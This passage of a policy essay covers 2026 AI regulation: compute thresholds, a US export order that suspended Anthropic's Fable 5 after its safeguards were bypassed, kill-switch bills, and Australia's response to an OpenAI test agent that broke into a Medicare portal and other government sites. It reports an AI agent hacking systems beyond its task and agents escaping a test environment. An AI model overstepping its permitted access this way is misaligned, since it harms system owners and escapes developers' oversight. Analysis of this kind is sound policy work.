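That is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. The estimate concerns how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may develop differently.

A threshold can also become too low, even though it may still miss small, dangerous models. As chips get cheaper, more companies train models above any fixed number of operations, including models well behind the best. The regulator then has to read risk reports about products that no longer worry anyone.

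The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, sets its threshold in money instead, covering systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour and 400 trillion operations a second per chip, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the hourly price halved, it would buy twice as many, so the threshold in operations would rise just as developers learned to build more capable systems with less computing power. At $2 per chip-hour, all of DeepSeek V3's training would have cost less than $6 million.

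### Ways to keep a law up to date

Legislators know that thresholds become outdated, and they have several ways to update the details without rewriting the law. For example, the EU can revise its code of practice for general-purpose models without amending the AI Act, so it can add new kinds of tests as researchers invent them. But the first version of the code took about ten months to write and came out two months after its deadline.

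Legislatures can also let officials change a law's definitions themselves. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. It can also designate a single model below the threshold, which is probably the quickest remedy when one company makes a surprising advance. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

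The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year afterwards. The Secretary would have to consider what the systems can do, how companies deploy them and whether the weights are available. This could correct the problem with the $100 million threshold. However, American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. A department that tried to complete this process in 90 days might lose in court.

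A review clause requires officials to examine a law by a fixed date but doesn't require anyone to change it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that, which is slow for this field. An expiry date puts more pressure on the legislature, which has to act or lose the law. It can also remove a protection by accident. An American law that shields companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 during a budget dispute, although it had broad support. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to emergency orders or a temporary ban on state laws than to basic safety duties.

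### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable's main safeguard, which passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

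Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 on Friday afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

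The two sides disagreed about nearly everything else. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique could help someone make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and warned that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop almost every new frontier model.

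After the dispute ended, Anthropic published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic also said the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The company had an obvious interest in these results, but other researchers could check the comparison if they had the Amazon report. The government has not published its own analysis.

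On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls on Fable, and it came back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and staff to help with testing.

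### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict civilian technology that could help a hostile state. Under the department's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The department can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without a public rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never as broadly as in the Anthropic directive. Before the directive, officials had apparently never used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

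*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds it at least plausible that export rules give the government this authority. The rules cover intangible information as well as goods. A model's weights are clearly technology, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, since ordinary users never receive them. The government has a better argument about the model's answers. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building such software, its answer might be an export.

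This theory covers dangerous answers, and most answers are harmless. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two. Rozenshtein also doubts that using a model over the internet is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

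Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, is more sceptical. It draws on the text of Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, the day after Rozenshtein wrote. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he restricted people from every country, so even a British nurse needed a licence to ask Fable about a spreadsheet. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

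The essay mainly argues that using Fable does not involve a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires. A release usually means handing over something like source code, the version of a program that people write. Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. The department has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

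Commerce could reply that a rival can "distil" a model, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But the deemed export rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. According to the essay, there is no good reason to treat distillation differently.

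Judging by the published letter, the Harvard essay has the stronger case, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The company Legion Legaltech made some of these arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June, but no court appears to have ruled on them. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It was preparing to go public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered that plan. The government could use the same power again without knowing whether it is lawful.

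### What R Street objected to

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised more practical objections. Inspectors can track a shipment of chips by serial number, but a model in the cloud involves no shipment to inspect. Foreign users can disguise their location, and an American can forward the model's answers to them. R Street concludes that a ban by nationality is unenforceable. This is a little too strong, because developers could verify their customers' identities in advance, as banks do. If Anthropic had done so, the order might have affected fewer people.

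R Street's complaint about consistency is harder to answer. If the bypass was dangerous because of what Fable did afterwards, and GPT-5.5 did the same, the government should have restricted both models or neither. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but without published criteria, no one could dismiss the suspicion. Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory clearance for new models.

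The think tank also feared that any future administration could use the same tool against an inconvenient company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing process, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because no such review was required. The order was fast partly because nobody outside Commerce had to approve it.

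### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6. The government had requested the delay but not ordered it. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* reported that only a small group of vetted partners could use the model, and that OpenAI had shared their details with the authorities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI explained that agencies had not yet built the review framework promised in Trump's executive order.

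CNA reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The company released the model to the public on 9 July. By then it had made what Altman called "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

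A White House official denied that the administration had approved the launch, telling Axios that no such permission "is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This is legally correct, but two weeks before OpenAI agreed to delay the launch, the government had shut down its main competitor's best product, so it is hard to call the delay entirely voluntary. If the talks made GPT-5.6 safer, the public doesn't know how, and the next developer can't copy the changes.

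### When a quick stop is worth its cost

The June order shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours if the developer obeys. It would have achieved much less against a model whose weights were already public, because the developer could not have recalled the copies. The order came three days after Fable's launch, although officials had a chance to raise concerns before release, when Anthropic worked with the US government and others to test the model's safeguards.

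Whether the order was worthwhile depends on three quantities. Shutting a model down for a day makes sense if

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that someone would use the model that day for an attack they could not otherwise carry out, H is the damage from that attack, and C is the cost of the shutdown to users and the company. If an attack would cause $5 billion in damage and each day offline cost $20 million, a shutdown would be justified at any daily chance above 0.4%.

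Officials may therefore be right to act on thin evidence when the possible damage is very large. But p counts only attacks that other available tools would not have made possible. If Anthropic's comparison was right, p was close to zero for this bypass, and a few days of testing could have shown that. Fable stayed offline for 18 days. The shutdown also disrupted security work, since companies could not use the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

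Nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. Just Security suggested that the department publish what the threat was, how to remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness. Anthropic is now drafting a shared scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily it can be discovered. A government could use a similar scale to decide when to issue and lift an order, though it shouldn't leave the scoring to the companies concerned.

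Rozenshtein and Anthropic both think Congress should create a proper process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism. The company therefore accepted that the government should have such a power, but objected to how the government used it.

### Shutdown bills and the EU's power to restrict a model

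Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a system and cut off particular users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and would have to report to Congress. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators.

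The EU already has a comparable power in Article 93 of the AI Act.

| | US order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials can act | Commerce sees a risk to national security | A defined incident has already occurred | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate |
| What they can demand | A licence for foreign nationals' access | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Measures to reduce risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
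| Company's chance to object | None before the order | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, then a federal appeals court | Normally at least ten working days beforehand, less if the matter is urgent; then the EU's courts |
| When the order ends | When Commerce decides | No fixed date | No fixed date |

The bill is faster than the European procedure and much clearer than the June letter. A company's petition would not suspend an emergency shutdown order. Defying the order could cost a company $20 million a day, about a sixth of daily revenue for one that takes in $47 billion a year. That penalty might not be enough by itself to make a company comply, but the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

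Its main weakness is that the Secretary must wait for an incident before acting. An incident qualifies if a system resists a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or if its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A newly discovered way to make a model write attack software would probably not qualify. The European Commission, by contrast, can act on a danger before it causes harm.

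Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that the bill's definition of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, requires a "controlled environment", and that OpenAI's agents had left theirs. It would still have to show that the bill covers an unreleased model.

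The bill could also miss new products, because it covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025. If a court treated each model as a separate technology, the government could not have used the bill against Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest, when the model might have been obsolete. The Secretary could fix this in the annual update, but Congress could fix it more reliably by counting a company's total AI revenue.

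Neither the bill nor Article 93 sets an expiry date for orders. The FRONTIER Act's final orders would be better because they lapse after 90 days unless renewed, and officials could issue them before anyone was hurt. Homeland Security's wider choice of measures would also help, since an official who can disable a single capability is less likely to hesitate than one who can only switch off a product that hospitals use.

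Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks the government is unlikely to use a shutdown power well in a real cyber emergency. He also told Reason that companies might treat the legal requirement as a ceiling and stop competing on safety (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants companies, not the government, to hold the switch (FOX 13 Seattle, *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*). In September he asked the Senate to pass his own AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. The attempt failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

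Kennedy has a point that a company's engineers can usually act faster than a federal department. But a company may hesitate to switch off its most profitable product, particularly if the danger falls on strangers. A law could require companies to act first and let the government step in if they didn't.

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027. In October Brett Guthrie, a senior House Republican, also backed a kill switch and hoped for some AI legislation by then, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu's bill was still in committee on 26 November.

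Officials can use even a good shutdown power quickly only if they are warned quickly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to conclude that the agents were its own. No official could have ordered it to stop them during that week, because nobody knew whom to order. The Kill Switch Act would then have allowed another 15 days for a report. In June, Commerce acted within days because Amazon's warning reached senior officials directly. Congress could require a company to give a first notice within 24 hours if its system is still out of control, even if the company doesn't yet know the cause.

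## Whether one country's law can reach foreign developers and open-weight models

The US Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic's offices, staff and bank accounts are in the United States. Most countries have no frontier developer. Their people use models trained by companies in California or Hangzhou, and those models can also harm people who never use them.

International law generally lets a country forbid acts abroad that cause harm at home. Enforcing the ban is harder, because the country's police can't search an office in San Francisco without American consent. The country therefore needs leverage over the foreign company, which could come from three sources.

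| Source of the hold | What a country can compel | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on its territory | Fines, damages and prosecutions after the event | The company may own nothing in the country, and prosecutors may be unable to prove fault |
| Access to its market | Tests, documents, audits and a local representative | The company can leave or launch later, and a developer that sells nothing there loses nothing |
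| Control of inputs such as chips, cloud services or sites for data centres | Conditions that apply before training begins | Few countries control an input that a developer can't get elsewhere |

American courts do not normally collect another country's fines, so a country's penalty for harm has little effect on an American company with no assets there. In 2021 Australia's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to delete its images of Australians. Three years later the commissioner's office gave up pursuing the company, without announcing that Clearview had complied.

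The United States has the strongest control over inputs. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, including chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology. DeepSeek still trained V3, using chips that Nvidia had slowed down to meet the American rules.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thinks his country has some control of this kind too. In his July 2026 speech *AI in Australia's interests*, he said AI needs "our land and energy and computing power", so "we can set the terms". A parliamentary committee later suggested requiring companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to them, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. But a company that dislikes the terms can build its data centre elsewhere, such as in Texas or Malaysia.

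### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

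OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching old test records. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September, and Albanese told the public five days later.

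83 days passed between the break-in and the email. For about the first 54, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so no reporting deadline could have helped. If California's 15-day rule had applied and had run from 12 August, the warning would have come about two weeks earlier. Watching agents while they work would have saved much more time. OpenAI has since begun monitoring training in real time, and it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

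A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon confirmed that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The committee had no practical way to make an executive in California attend. Presumably Kwon came because OpenAI wants to do business in Australia.

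### What Australian law could punish

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the breach "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The most relevant offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, in section 478.1 of the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026). A person commits it by intentionally causing access to such data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

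Australia's computer offences can apply to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, so distance is not the main obstacle. It also matters little that the agent did the hacking, because under the Code a person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI built the agent, gave it the task and connected it to the internet.

As in the United States and Britain, the prosecution would struggle to prove intention and knowledge. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. Intention and knowledge are slightly easier to prove in Australia than in most countries. Legal 500's *Australia White Collar* (2025) explains that a company can have the necessary intention or knowledge if it tacitly or impliedly allowed the offence. A prosecutor can prove this,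 for example, by showing that the company's culture tolerated or encouraged lawbreaking. But the prosecutor would need evidence that OpenAI tolerated break-ins, and careless supervision of its agents might not be enough.

Even a conviction would have cost OpenAI little. Under the usual formula for converting prison terms into corporate fines, the maximum fine would have been about A$198,000, or US$138,000. By comparison, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents.

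Other laws were less help. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, mentions the Privacy Act as well as the Criminal Code, but that Act protects personal information, and the agent does not seem to have taken any. Australia also had no duties on frontier developers that it could enforce. Until July 2026 it had relied on voluntary AI guidance and existing law, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). A September briefing for the responsible minister said the breach had no regulatory implications, which was a fair description of the law at the time.

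In early November the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. Australia could get an apology and technical help from OpenAI, but apparently no penalty.

### What Australia plans to require

On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate for frontier developers and create a regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls at every stage of development, independent evaluation of models and rapid reporting of incidents. The announcement did not specify which companies the law would cover, how large the penalties would be or when the duties would begin. Information Age, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, expects a bill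 in 2027.

The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for AI developers, much like Britain's offence for corporate fraud. Tech Policy Press's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a similar offence based on British and American law.

According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers want the duties to apply to all frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia". This condition of market access would probably cover the June test, even though the agent was not a product, because OpenAI does business in Australia. A developer with no Australian customers or staff would be much harder to control, even if its agent did the same thing.

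The Australian parliamentary committee's final report calls for evaluators with "employee-like access" to work inside each developer. It suggests that a company training models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of government AI safety institutes (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). Australia might then have to rely on American or British testers to evaluate an American developer's models, and those testers currently examine models only when companies agree.

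The committee would also stop regulators from using a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, although they could still investigate independently. This protection lets some misconduct go unpunished, but it is easier to justify for foreign developers than for domestic ones, because Australian officials can't readily search records in California and may learn of a breach only if the company tells them.

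### Whether companies adapt or stay away

The EU already attaches conditions like these to its market. Article 2 of its AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the model's technical documents available and deals with the AI Office. Because fines depend on worldwide turnover, even a developer with modest European sales can face a large fine. But a Commission order to withdraw a model covers only the EU, so the model can keep running in California.

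Companies sometimes respond to European rules by changing a product everywhere. Apple gave all its new iPhones a USB-C port in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline for a common charger. While ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy that year, OpenAI gave users around the world a way to keep their conversations out of training. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". The effect depends partly on whether one worldwide version is cheaper than several.

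At other times companies withhold the product. In 2024 Meta kept its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed several iPhone features there, including its AI tools, because of the EU's competition rules for digital markets.

A frontier developer's likely response depends on the duty. A company can easily add a content filter for one country. It has less reason to limit protection of its model weights to Europe, since a thief could use them anywhere. A thorough test of a model also gives every country the same information, provided the company shares the results. There is still little evidence that the AI Act's safety duties have changed practice worldwide, because the Commission has enforced them for only four months and many companies had already begun similar work voluntarily.

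### American pressure

A country that restricts American models may also face pressure from the American government. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory and to restrict their access to American chips. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. According to Bloomberg, the planned EU proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions again.

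Such threats have worked better on some governments than on others. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU, a much larger trading partner, went ahead with its fine against Google in July 2026 despite earlier threats.

Governments may also hold back without any threat. Tech Policy Press notes that after the July attack, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which made commercial sense for a smaller company. Australia is trying to persuade the same developers to train models there, partly because it expects to gain influence over them. But a government that has just attracted a large data centre may be reluctant to fine its owner.

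### A combined market

LaForge and Orr propose making access to middle powers' combined markets depend on testing and audits, which would give these countries more influence. PYMNTS mentions India, Japan, Brazil, South Korea, South Africa and the EU's member states, whose economies together produce somewhat more than that of the United States.

The size of a country's market matters most when its demands are expensive to meet. Suppose a developer earns $47 billion a year, and required tests would delay its new model by three months. If the model would add 5% to its revenue, a worldwide delay would cost it about $588 million in sales. A country that provides 1% of the company's revenue, or $470 million a year, could not force it to accept the delay, because leaving the country would be cheaper. A group of countries that provides 30%, or about $14 billion, probably could.

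But the company might be able to release the model on time elsewhere and three months late within the group, which would cost only $176 million. This would do little for the group's safety, since a criminal in another country could use the model from the first day. The condition would work better if a company had to complete the tests before releasing the model anywhere. To prevent another Medicare breach, the condition would also have to cover internal tests in which agents can reach the internet.

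According to PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents, but aviation may be a closer one. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China, the EU and several other governments grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did. They could rely on their bans because an aircraft has to enter a country's airspace to endanger people there. An AI agent, however, can attack a country where its developer has never sold anything.

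The coalition would also be hard to hold together, because Washington could offer one member lower tariffs to leave and companies could promise it data centres. Members also depend on the models they would be threatening to exclude. During the export-control dispute of June 2026, Australian researchers and companies lost access to the most advanced models, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry. A long exclusion would leave hospitals and security teams with weaker tools than their attackers might have.

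Even so, the proposal is useful for demands that would burden a developer much less than losing the market, such as prompt incident reports and an annual audit. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting. If several countries used the same form and deadline, the company would have even less reason to refuse. The group is less likely to get a developer to withhold a finished model from the rest of the world for long.

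### Open-weight models

A shutdown order doesn't work once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can copy them and neither the developer nor a government can find and delete every copy. Users can also retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

National law can still apply at several points, most usefully before a developer publishes a model, when a regulator can require it to test what the model would do without its safeguards. The EU's safety duties for models with systemic risk cover open-weight ones too. These duties work for developers that care about the European market. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a European regulator can't stop a company from publishing its weights in China.

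After a model's weights are published, a government can order websites in its territory to remove them, though copies will remain elsewhere. It can also require cloud companies to check who rents their chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on eight 80-gigabyte chips. At $2 an hour each, those chips cost $16 an hour to rent. That price would stop few criminals, but a careful cloud company might notice a suspicious customer. Smaller models can run on people's own computers, where nobody else can see them.

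The law can also punish users. Under section 478.3 of Australia's Criminal Code, possessing data with intent to use it for a serious computer offence is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Model weights are data, so somebody in Australia who downloads a model for a cyberattack on a hospital may be guilty before the attack begins. This does not help against an attacker whom the police can't identify or whose country won't extradite him.

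### What a few months' lag is worth

Open-weight models usually gain the same dangerous abilities as closed models, but later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In late 2024, Epoch had estimated a gap of about a year, although it measured the gap differently then.

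After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that open-source models "will soon reach comparable capabilities", as quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. A lag of four to seven months from July 2026 would put that between November 2026 and February 2027. It could happen later, because the attack involved an unreleased research model that may have been more capable than any model on sale.

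The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a government time to prepare. Officials can give hospitals and software companies early access to the best closed models so they can find weaknesses in their own systems, and can replace systems that are too old to repair. Officials have more time if they learn of a dangerous ability before the model is released. If a developer reports it two months before launch and open-weight models follow four months after launch, defenders have six months instead of four.

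Six months is a short time for a government to act. After the Medicare breach, Australia's Home Affairs department ordered a stocktake of government systems that AI agents might exploit. The stocktake is due in March 2027, nine months after the break-in, and will only identify weak systems, which someone must then fix. The mismatch is worse in biology, where developing a vaccine and building the factories to make it usually takes years.

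The estimates are also averages, so a single Chinese release could suddenly close most of the gap, and a thief who stole a closed model's weights would not have to wait. Strict rules for closed developers don't widen the gap by themselves. If an American law delayed the leading closed models by three months and Chinese developers carried on at the same pace, a four-month gap would shrink to one. Criminals would get the ability no sooner, but defenders would have a shorter head start with the better tools unless the developer shared them during the delay.

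### What would show whether a country's reach is adequate

Australia's planned law could provide good evidence of whether one country can regulate foreign developers, because Australia is rich but has little power over them. If OpenAI and a leading Chinese developer both let evaluators examine their models before release, and one of them paid a large fine for a late report, that would show that even a country with a medium-sized market can enforce some important duties. It would be a bad sign if the government weakened the bill after a tariff threat, or if developers launched their models in Australia months later than elsewhere.

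A harder test would be an attack by an agent whose developer does no business in the victim's country. If the developer's home government investigated and made the company pay, the victim's country could cope even without power over the company. If nothing happened, as with Clearview, the victim's country's law would protect people only from companies that wanted to do business there.

For open-weight models, government testers could remove the safeguards from each important new release and use the model to attack copies of real public systems, including the old Medicare portal. For each flaw the model found, they should record whether operators had fixed it before the weights were released. A country whose hospitals and utilities regularly passed this test could tolerate a four-month lag. If they regularly failed, the country would need either faster repairs or an agreement with the countries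 where developers publish the weights.
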